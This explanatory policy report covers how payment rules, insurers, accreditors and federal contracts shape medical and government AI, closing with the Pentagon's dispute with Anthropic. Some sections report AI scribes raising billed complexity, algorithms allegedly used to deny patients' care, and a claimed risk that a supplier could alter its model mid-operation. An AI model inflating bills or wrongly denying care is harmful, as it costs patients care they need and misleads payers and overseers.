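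Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind* attributes the scarcity of billing codes for radiology tools mainly to the lack of such studies. If so, payers are withholding money from weakly tested devices, but that hasn't yet persuaded many developers to test them better. Some developers can earn money without payers. About half of the women who have mammograms at RadNet pay for its AI reading themselves, which brings in roughly $30 million a year.

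Getting a billing code doesn't prove that a device helps patients. The AMA wants published studies before it grants a permanent code. But Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of MedPAC, the independent agency that advises Congress on Medicare, says in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* that the process "does not rely on a clinical effectiveness standard".

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the evidence behind paid and unpaid devices, or documented a developer that ran a better trial because an American payer asked for one. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret because devices with strong evidence are more likely to be paid for. The end of Medicare's breakthrough shortcut to add-on payments offers a better test. If payment rules influence research, developers of breakthrough devices should run more trials that measure patients'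 health, while other developers change less.

Independent evidence on FFR-CT came long after Medicare began paying for it in 2018. In March 2026, *Health Affairs* published a study of its effects by Anna Zink, Michael Chernew and Hannah Neprash. As Zink explained on the journal's podcast, *A Health Podyssey*, the researchers compared changes in testing, spending and patients' health between doctors who adopted FFR-CT and doctors who didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any differences between the two groups that stay constant over time.

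Doctors who adopted the software ordered fewer invasive angiograms, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries. Their patients also had somewhat fewer serious problems over the following year. But the doctors ordered more of the detailed CT scans that the software needs, and spending on heart tests per newly diagnosed patient went up. Zink attributes the increase to the high price of the software and the cost of the scans, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. The study didn't count later savings, such as those from preventing heart attacks.

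This is encouraging evidence about an AI tool that Medicare pays for, though the software may not explain all of the results. A practice that adopts FFR-CT might also buy a better scanner or hire a heart specialist at about the same time. The researchers also did not test whether Medicare's conditions had improved the software. But Medicare's payments made the study possible, because doctors submitted claims that the researchers could trace.

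### How the form of payment changes use

A payer can pay a fee each time a doctor uses AI, include AI in a fixed payment for a larger service (a bundled payment), or pay for results. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients a year. Its doctors can tell from symptoms that an AI analysis might improve treatment for 300 of them and would not help the other 700. The vendor charges $100 per analysis. If the hospital analyses all 300, 150 will reach a treatment target, such as a safe cholesterol level, a year later.

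The table shows the hospital's yearly profit from AI under invented payment rates. Each rate would cost Medicare $75,000 if the hospital analysed only the right 300 patients.

| What Medicare pays | AI on nobody | AI on the 300 | AI on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 per analysis | $0 | $45,000 | $150,000 |
| An extra $75 for every scan, with or without AI | $75,000 | $45,000 | –$25,000 |
| $500 for each patient who reaches the target | $0 | $45,000 | –$25,000 |

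If Medicare pays a fee per analysis, the hospital earns most by running the software on everyone. Medicare would then pay $250,000, including $175,000 for 700 analyses with no health benefit. Those analyses would also produce some false alarms, some of which would lead to invasive tests.

With a bundled payment, the hospital earns most by not using the software, unless using it on the 300 saves more than the $30,000 in fees. For example, avoiding more than 15 invasive tests that cost the hospital $2,000 each would be enough. Preventing a heart attack five years later wouldn't save the hospital anything under this payment.

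Payment for results works best in the table, but hospitals could game it by leaving out sicker patients. Suppose 200 of the 300 patients have a 70% chance of reaching the target and the 100 sicker patients have a 10% chance. Each sicker patient would earn the hospital $50 on average and cost it $100, so leaving out all 100 would raise its profit from $45,000 to $50,000. Medicare could reduce this problem by paying more for success with sicker patients, but it would still pay for some patients who would have reached the target without AI.

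Hospitals and vendors have noticed that per-use fees reward more use. After Medicare began paying for software that looks for heart disease on scans taken for other reasons, an executive pointed out that every chest CT for pneumonia or an injury could also be checked for heart disease, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems are exploring AI-powered opportunistic screening*. Some of those checks will find disease that doctors would otherwise have missed, but the hospital gets paid whether or not the result is useful. *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software* (Palmer, 2026) reports that MedPAC has cautioned against separate payments for software because they could drive overuse.

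Fixed payments seem to have the opposite problem in practice. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a survey of 276 organisations in arrangements that reward providers for keeping patients' total costs down. Only a third had adopted digital tools for a high-priority chronic condition. The prospect of later savings may not persuade a clinic to buy software, retrain staff and reorganise its work now.

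Setting the price is also difficult, because software costs a lot to develop and little to run. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a program and $2 each time it runs. Its average cost is $202 per use over 50,000 uses, but $22 over 500,000. Medicare would pay about nine times the average cost if it set the rate at $202 and use then grew to 500,000. If Medicare paid $22 from the start, the developer might never build the program.

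Medicare can't solve this just by checking what hospitals pay, because a vendor can charge more when it knows Medicare will cover the price. For many years, according to Zink, only one company had FDA permission to sell FFR-CT, so it largely determined the price. PHTI proposes that rates start high enough to attract developers, then fall as use grows and evidence accumulates. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (Parikh and Helmchen, 2022) suggests advance market commitments, in which a payer promises to buy a product at an agreed price if it meets a set standard. That could improve the evidence more directly, because the developer would know before starting a trial what it had to prove.

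### Medicare's experiment with paying for results

ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), the Medicare model that pays for results in chronic illness, launched in July 2026 and will run for ten years. More than 150 organisations joined at the start, according to PHTI. They receive a fixed amount per patient per year and decide how to divide the work between staff and software. The rates, listed in Mondaq's *CMS ACCESS Model Update*, include the patient's 20% share.

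| Condition | Initial period | Follow-on period |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart, kidney or metabolic conditions | $360 | $180 |
| Other heart, kidney or metabolic conditions | $420 | $210 |
| Muscle, bone or joint conditions | $180 | None listed |
| Mental health conditions | $180 | $90 |

Under ACCESS, Medicare holds back half of the payment until it knows whether patients have met their health targets. Even the highest rate comes to $35 a month, which pays for little of a nurse's time. PHTI expects the low rates to push organisations towards highly automated care, although ACCESS doesn't require them to use AI.

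ACCESS gives organisations a good reason to drop an AI tool that doesn't work, because they lose money if, for example, software meant to control blood pressure fails. But a target can miss some kinds of harm. A program that raised drug doses too aggressively could meet its blood pressure target while causing more dizziness and falls among older patients. To discourage this, Medicare would need to count those harms and reduce payment for them.

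CMS is expanding ACCESS before any patient has completed a full year in it. The additions include chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco (Vaidya, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, 2026). In November, CMS was sending Medicare patients letters about the programme, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from the pharmacists' association NCPA. Health plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt a similar approach by 2028.

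It will be hard to tell how much of any improvement is due to the payment method, because organisations choose whether to join and those that do may be unusually good at managing these conditions. CMS could learn more by introducing the new conditions in randomly chosen areas first and comparing patients there with similar patients elsewhere.

### Does payment depend on performance after launch?

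An AI device can get worse after Medicare starts paying for it. The developer may release a faulty update, or the hospital may buy a scanner that produces slightly different images. Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from those in the original tests.

Medicare's usual payments don't depend on whether a program's performance has drifted. The billing code doesn't identify which company's program analysed a scan, or which version, so researchers can't use it to find out whether an update caused more errors. CMS could require hospitals to put the product and version on each claim.

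It could then compare the software's results with later tests. For FFR-CT, the natural choice is the pressure-wire measurement that doctors take during an angiogram. But doctors use the software partly to decide who needs an angiogram, so patients with reassuring results are less likely to have one. The comparison would therefore reveal false alarms more easily than missed disease.

CMS can make coverage conditional on collecting evidence, but Navathe says it has rarely done so because the process is complex and slow. Palmer describes a milder incentive that CMS proposed in July 2026. Doctors would get credit in Medicare's performance scoring for setting up AI governance and monitoring, including for tools that write notes or summarise research. The effect on safety would depend on whether doctors fixed the problems they found.

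CMS has proposed that the laboratory fee schedule no longer include algorithms that reanalyse laboratory data. This change could reduce oversight. Annie Scrimenti, a former policy director at the Association for Molecular Pathology, warned that AI-only tests could end up in a "no-man's-land" that neither laboratory certification nor the FDA clearly covers.

Billing data are especially poor at revealing when a program works worse for some groups. If few poor or disabled patients get FFR-CT, there will be few claims to show whether it fails them more often. A payer could require developers to report accuracy for each group, although small groups would need extra testing to get reliable numbers. Parikh and Helmchen suggest paying developers for reducing bias.

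### Germany's prescribed health apps

Germany ties payment more directly to later proof. Under a 2019 law, doctors can prescribe approved health apps, known as DiGA. Public insurers, which cover about 90% of the population, pay for them. The scheme covers apps whether or not they use AI.

The federal regulator, BfArM, checks each app's safety, functioning, data protection and effect on care. According to *Built to Run but Stuck in First Gear* (2026), an app without enough proof of benefit can get provisional approval while its maker runs a trial. If the trial succeeds, the maker negotiates a long-term price with the insurers, and if it fails, the app can lose its place on the list. Patients may therefore use an app that turns out not to help, but only for a limited time.

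MyBusinessFuture's *423,000 Prescription Digital Health Apps* cites figures from the consulting firm McKinsey, which counted 59 apps on Germany's list of prescription health apps, 41 of them permanent and 18 still on trial. Another ten had left the list, four of them because their makers withdrew them for economic reasons. The figures don't show how many of the other six failed to prove a benefit. Even so, German rules require evidence of benefit for continued payment, whereas a company in the United States can keep a billing code for years without showing that patients do better.

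Since January 2026, at least 20% of the payment for each app must depend on its performance, according to Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026). At the average price of €361 per prescription, that is at least €72. Makers must also survey how long and how often patients use their apps, but frequent use is a weak sign of benefit. A patient might stop using a back pain app because the pain has gone, and a maker could increase use by sending more reminders without improving anyone's health.

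Arnold, Hasse and colleagues (2025), in *Stellschrauben für erfolgreiche Governance-Strukturen bei DiGA*, raise questions about how to use patients' own reports and who should do the measuring. If makers collect the data that determine their pay, they have an interest in the results. An independent body could collect the data or check a sample.

Industry groups object to the whole approach. vfa's *Neue DiGA-Verordnung sorgt für mehr Bürokratie statt für bessere Versorgung* (2026), a joint statement with other associations, says the new rules add paperwork without visible benefit for care. eurocom's *Anwendungsbegleitende Erfolgsmessungen und erfolgsabhängige Preisbestandteile bei DiGAs streichen* (2025) asks the government to abolish the measurements and the performance-based payments. These groups speak for companies that could lose money under the rules, but the cost of measurement is a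 legitimate concern for small makers. The government could limit this cost by collecting a few health outcomes for every app and dropping measures that don't predict whether patients improve.

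## How do payers and malpractice insurers treat AI in everyday medicine?

Much of the AI that American doctors use every day has no billing code. The most familiar example is the AI scribe, software that records a visit and drafts the doctor's note. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with insurers, hospitals and technology companies, cites a survey in which every large health system questioned had adopted AI for clinical documentation. Payers don't pay separately for the scribe, but the note it drafts helps determine how much they pay for the visit.

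### Do AI scribes raise bills?

Doctors bill for an office visit at one of several levels of complexity, and the note has to support the level they choose. A fuller note can therefore justify a higher bill for the same care, which raises the payer's costs. The higher bill may be accurate, for example when the doctor always treated three conditions but used to write down only two, or it may be upcoding, which means billing for more than the care justifies.

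The most careful evidence comes from a University of California, San Francisco study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). It compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who didn't, before and after adoption. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), Medicare's measure of the work and expense a service involves. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than the others, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates, and payers did not deny more of their claims.

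Little of that gain seems to have come from billing more per visit. Adopters billed only 0.04 more RVUs per visit, or about $1.30, but saw 0.8 more patients a week. If an average visit was worth 2 RVUs, the extra visits would account for 1.6 of the 1.81 RVUs. The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also can't separate accurate coding from upcoding.

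Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports that one health system earned $1,004 more per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure. The two aren't directly comparable, because private insurers usually pay more than Medicare. Insurers and hospitals still argue about scribes in public. But Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told Trang (2026) that investors, health plans and providers all agreed in private that scribes were increasing coding intensity, the average complexity of what providers bill.

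A separate dispute concerns AI that searches hospital records for diagnoses to bill. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimated that a sharp rise in complex cases cost its members $942 million between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, conditions other than the main reason for treatment, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). One example was anaemia after major bowel surgery, which software can spot from a single blood test. Adding it to the claim can move the patient into a higher-paying category. The association found no matching change in the care patients received.

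The evidence that AI caused the increase is mostly about timing. A researcher quoted in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* described a sudden jump in complex coding while hospitals were adopting the technology. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population. Ageing would normally produce a gradual rise, not a jump. But software could cause a jump without anyone cheating if it finds real anaemia that doctors used to leave off the bill.

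### Why lower payments may encourage more scribes

Some insurers have responded with cuts, including across-the-board downcoding, which means paying for complex visits as if they were simpler. PHTI says the effect isn't yet known. A simple example suggests a problem. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 visits a year, and an insurer pays $90 for a simple visit and $130 for a complex one. A scribe raises the number of complex visits from 400 to 500, and the insurer then cuts its rate for complex visits to $122.

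| | Clinic without a scribe | Clinic with a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Complex visits | 400 | 500 |
| Income before the cut | $106,000 | $110,000 |
| Income after the cut | $102,800 | $106,000 |

After the cut, the clinic with a scribe earns what it earned before it bought one, while the clinic without a scribe loses $3,200 and now has a good reason to buy one. The cut also applies equally to accurate and exaggerated notes.

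Audits cost more, but they can separate added diagnoses that led to care from those that did not. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) reports that lawyers and auditors have begun to read AI-written notes closely. An auditor could check whether the patient received any treatment or monitoring for an added diagnosis, and the payer could refuse payment if not. This would give vendors a reason to build software that links every suggested code to something the doctor did.

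So far, payment seems to be pushing the software toward higher billing rather than caution. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and the "coding arms race", notes that Ambience Healthcare advertised in July 2025 that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". Doximity offers a basic scribe for free, so rivals have to compete on features beyond transcription, including support for higher-complexity coding. There appears to be no published case of a vendor making its product more cautious because insurers cut payments.

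In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs* (LaPointe, 2026), billing companies blame the billing system rather than AI. They have an interest in saying so, but they are right that a system that pays more for longer notes will reward software that writes them. The workshop participants also saw payment policy as the most effective tool. For example, a fixed payment per patient would remove the reward for adding detail, although it would also reward providing less care.

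### When a private Medicare plan uses an algorithm to deny care

Insurers also use AI to decide whether to pay. Under prior authorisation, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before providing it. Medicare Advantage plans made nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024, according to figures from the research group KFF cited in a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF, 2026).

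Two federal regulations limit how Medicare Advantage plans can use algorithms, although neither mentions AI. Under 42 CFR 422.101(c), a plan must judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, "physician recommendations, and clinical notes". Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), "a physician or other appropriate health care professional" with relevant expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. CMS's 2024 guidance on algorithms gave the example of nursing home care, where software may predict how long a patient will need to stay, but the plan can't stop paying based on that prediction alone. In November 2024, CMS proposed rules specifically about AI, but it decided the following April not to finalise them.

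There is little public evidence on whether plans comply. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 13% of a sample of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2024 a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. Both findings cover the period before the current rules took effect in 2024, so they help explain why CMS acted but don't show whether the rules have worked.

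Families of UnitedHealthcare customers have sued the company, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to cut off nursing home care. The company says the program doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those based on the insurance contract continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Patients and doctors appeal only 12% of Medicare Advantage denials, but 82% of those appeals succeed, according to figures PHTI cites. Out of 1,000 denials, about 98 are successfully appealed and 880 are never challenged. Doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, so the unchallenged denials may contain a smaller share of mistakes. The figures also don't show which denials involved AI. CMS could estimate how many unchallenged denials are mistaken by auditing a random sample, and could track AI use by requiring plans to record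 what software they used for each denial.

### WISeR, Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial of it, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Technology companies review the requests and can use AI to do so. A doctor can skip the request, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

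Software can approve a request on its own, but a licensed clinician must review every denial, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician.

Companies in CMS's WISeR model earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they deny care. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a Government Accountability Office decision, explains that CMS instead pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out several protections. A company earns nothing for a denial that a doctor or patient gets overturned. It receives only one payment per patient for each service, bears the cost of reviewing resubmissions, and loses part of its payment if audits find inaccurate or late decisions.

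Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands, and receives 100 requests that should qualify but have weak paperwork. If it approves them, it earns nothing. If it denies them all, half the doctors give up, and the other half resubmit once and win, it earns $5,000. Reviewing the 50 resubmissions at $45 each, in the middle of PHTI's estimate of what a review cycle costs health plans, would take $2,250 of that, leaving the company $2,750 from wrongly denying care.

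The quality penalty could reverse this incentive. Records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit show that a low score reduces payments by 5% to 10%. If the company also earned $90,000 from 900 justified denials, a 10% penalty on all its payments would cost more than it gained from the unjustified ones. The incentive therefore depends heavily on whether CMS's audits are thorough enough to catch unjustified denials. CMS can also remove a company from the trial.

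The first months went badly. EFF found that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. One request waited 83 days for an answer that should have taken three. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter and later said it had fixed most of the causes. The warning letters show that CMS was supervising the companies, but not how many patients missed care they needed.

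The company initially approved 62% of requests in Texas, and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis described by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). If those figures are right, human review more than halved the number of requests without approval, which is a strong reason to keep it. Medicare Advantage plans approve 92% nationally, but WISeR covers services that CMS chose because doctors often provide them unnecessarily, so a lower rate isn't surprising.

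Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first results in *JAMA* in October, comparing the six states with the rest of the country. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not fall significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The researchers couldn't tell whether the patients had needed the care.

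The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, possibly because doctors learned what paperwork to submit. Delays may also explain some of the early drop, since hospitals in Washington reported waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that used to take about two weeks in total. The drop does not show that AI made good decisions, because having to ask permission may itself discourage some doctors. Innovaccer, the company covering Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

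WISeR's future is uncertain. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the trial to Congress before it took effect, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The temporary spending law that leaves it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Payers as both users and rule-makers

CMS tells private plans that an algorithm can't be the basis for denying care, yet it pays technology companies more when they deny it. Human review is required in both cases, so CMS isn't breaking its own rule. But it has a conflict of interest, because it sets the coverage criteria, chooses the companies, audits them and keeps most of the savings. Private insurers have a similar conflict when they cut payments because of hospitals' AI while using their own AI to review the claims. Medicare Advantage plans can also profit from software that finds extra diagnoses, because CMS pays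 them more for sicker patients.

Workshop participants described "bot wars", in which one side's software sends requests and the other's replies with questions. Neither side has much reason to publish its error rate. An outside body could audit both by checking the same sample of patient records for exaggerated diagnoses and wrongful denials.

### Malpractice insurance

Malpractice insurance covers liability for harm that doctors and hospitals cause to patients. An AI scribe could cause such harm by, for example, recording that a patient still takes a blood thinner they have stopped. Scribes' mistakes can be hard to detect, according to Brady (2026) in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*. The doctor takes responsibility for the note by signing it, so the doctor's insurer may have to pay for the software's mistake.

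Malpractice insurers have mainly responded with advice to doctors, such as reading every note before signing it and telling patients that software is recording them. There is little public evidence that they have excluded clinical AI from their policies, as general business insurers have begun to do with generative AI. Under an exclusion as broad as W.R. Berkley's, a doctor could lose cover for any claim in which an AI scribe had written part of the record.

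No malpractice insurer appears to have published premiums that vary with a doctor's use of AI. Insurers usually base premiums mainly on specialty, location and past claims. It may take years to learn whether AI scribes make lawsuits more or less likely, because patients often sue long after the visit and the claim file may not show who or what wrote the note. Insurers could start by asking applicants which AI tools they use and recording AI's role in every claim, so that they can learn from this data as anaesthetists' insurers did from theirs.

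Malpractice law may already discourage some of the coding that payers complain about. If software adds anaemia to a patient's record to support a higher bill and nobody treats it, the patient's lawyer can later use the note as evidence that the doctor knew about it. This gives clinics a financial reason to remove diagnoses they don't intend to act on, although the higher payment is immediate and a lawsuit may never come.

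### Hospital accreditation

Hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions to receive Medicare payments. Most show this through accreditation by a private body that CMS has approved. The Joint Commission is the largest of these bodies. A hospital that loses its accreditation has to satisfy government inspectors instead or risk losing its Medicare income, so accreditors have considerable influence.

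In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry-led group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. They recommended that hospitals make someone responsible for AI, test tools for bias, monitor them after installation, and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. The guidance would cover AI scribes, which generally don't need FDA authorisation. They also announced plans for a voluntary certification.

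The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without risking its accreditation. The Joint Commission could give it much more force by making parts of it, starting with monitoring, a condition of accreditation. But its inspectors typically visit every three years, and a vendor may update an AI scribe many times between visits. The inspectors would need to check whether the hospital had retested the software after each major update, rather than whether it had a policy on AI.

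## What do large buyers require of AI suppliers?

A hospital can use its contract with a vendor to require a test of whether an AI scribe still works after an update, without waiting for its accreditor to ask. Any buyer can set such conditions, but vendors find it harder to refuse a large one. The US federal government is the easiest large buyer to study because it publishes many of its terms.

### How a purchase condition works

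Suppose a federal agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about student loans. It publishes a tender, a document inviting suppliers to bid, requiring the chatbot to answer at least 95% of 500 test questions correctly. Suppliers whose chatbots fall short have to improve them or lose the sale. A condition has the most force at this stage because the agency can still choose another supplier without paying to switch.

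The agency then writes the requirement into the contract, along with how it will measure the result and what happens if the chatbot fails. The winning supplier provides evidence, such as its own test results, a certificate, or a description of how the developer trained the model. These documents are easy to check, but they show only what the supplier says about its chatbot. An audit, in which the agency or an outsider runs the tests, provides better evidence. The agency has to repeat the audit because the supplier may replace the underlying model during the contract.

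If the chatbot fails, the agency can withhold payment, suspend use or terminate the contract. Termination is often a weaker threat than it looks, because changing suppliers can cost more than tolerating the failures. For example, if the chatbot's mistakes cost the agency $150,000 a year, the contract has two years left, and moving to another supplier would cost $400,000, both the agency and the supplier can calculate that leaving would cost $100,000 more than staying.

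### What the White House tells agencies to buy

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI. It requires testing beforehand and human oversight for uses with serious consequences, such as deciding who gets a benefit. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, including contract terms on what suppliers may do with government data. Both replaced the previous administration's memos, according to a 2026 Department of Energy letter to contracting staff. The new memos bind agencies, so they affect suppliers only through the contracts that agencies sign.

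In a third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, OMB's director, Vought (2025), told agencies how to apply "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. Any new contract for a large language model must address two principles. The model must be truthful when asked for facts and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be politically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

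The memo sets no error rate and no pass mark. At a minimum, an agency must ask the supplier for four things:

- the policy on acceptable uses
- a model card or similar document, which describes the model and often includes test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad answers

A supplier could provide all four without changing its model. Agencies can also ask for more, including the developer's instructions to the model that users don't normally see and the results of any bias tests. One such test uses paired prompts, such as requests for a speech praising a Republican senator and another praising a Democrat, to check whether the model treats them alike.

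Paired prompts work well for testing speeches but less well for testing factual answers. If the evidence strongly favours one party's position on a question, a truthful answer will look one-sided, and a model trained to sound balanced would mislead the user. An agency that treats balance as proof of neutrality could therefore make a model less accurate.

Vought tells agencies to state in contracts that the requirements are material to payment, so that they can end the contract of a supplier that refuses to fix a problem. The wording could also expose a supplier that lies about compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow its requirements for those systems where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

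### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main civilian buyer, substantially changed its AI clause between drafts. The first version, from early 2026, would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia then objected to other parts of the clause, including the "unbiased AI principles".

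GSA released the final text of the clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a class deviation, meaning GSA changed its own contract terms without formal rulemaking. The clause binds suppliers whose contracts include it, but GSA still plans to propose it as a regulation and take public comments, so the wording could change again.

According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and removes the ban on building in partisan judgments. Instead, the supplier must make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that gives accurate, objective answers and acknowledges uncertainty, so a wrong answer from the student loan chatbot would not necessarily break the contract. Vought's memo still requires agencies to address both principles, so some may need to add their own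 wording on neutrality.

The government's right to test probably matters more than the duty to try. Agencies may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft would have allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

Suppliers must also tell the government within seven days if a change materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less accurate. They have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An agency can't tell from a notice whether the new model still works for its own purposes, so the clause also gives it access to the replacement model and a chance to test it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the same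 combination of notice, access and testing to private companies.

If the government terminates a contract because of the supplier's failure, the supplier owes the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the order. In the student loan example, suppose the order was worth $1 million and the whole $400,000 cost of moving counted as removal. The agency could recover $250,000, so leaving would cost it $150,000 and save it $300,000 in mistakes. Leaving would now be worthwhile, and the supplier would have more reason to fix the chatbot.

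The clause overrides a supplier's standard terms where the two conflict, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. It applies only when the government is buying the AI, so it usually doesn't cover a consulting firm that uses a chatbot internally to draft a report for an agency. When an agency buys through a reseller, the obligations pass down to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer further up the supply chain may never sign anything, and Vought accepts that the information agencies can get will depend on that developer's willingness to cooperate.

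| Federal terms | Status | What they require of a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's April 2025 memos | In force | Little directly, but agencies must test high-impact uses |
| OMB's "unbiased AI" memo | In force until December 2027 | Truthful and politically neutral answers, with no pass mark |
| GSA's AI clause | In force since October 2026, with formal rulemaking to come | Reasonable efforts at accuracy, and notice if guardrails weaken |
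| Defense Department's AI strategy memo | Issued in January 2026 | No supplier limits on lawful uses |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power to remove restrictions. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

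In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. It held that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, makes the strongest version of this argument. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or limit a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

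Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI can do. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

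Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence, and signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the official who wrote its justification emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have disagreed.

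In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The department had justified them by saying that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Lin found that Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, denied the company a fair process, and misused a law meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

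The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the department's action under the other law. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that both judges in the majority had stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable AI is. That concern applies to every company's models, so on this reasoning the department could exclude almost any AI supplier it said it didn't trust.

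On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it. For now, the department's exclusion stands under the law the appeals court considered.

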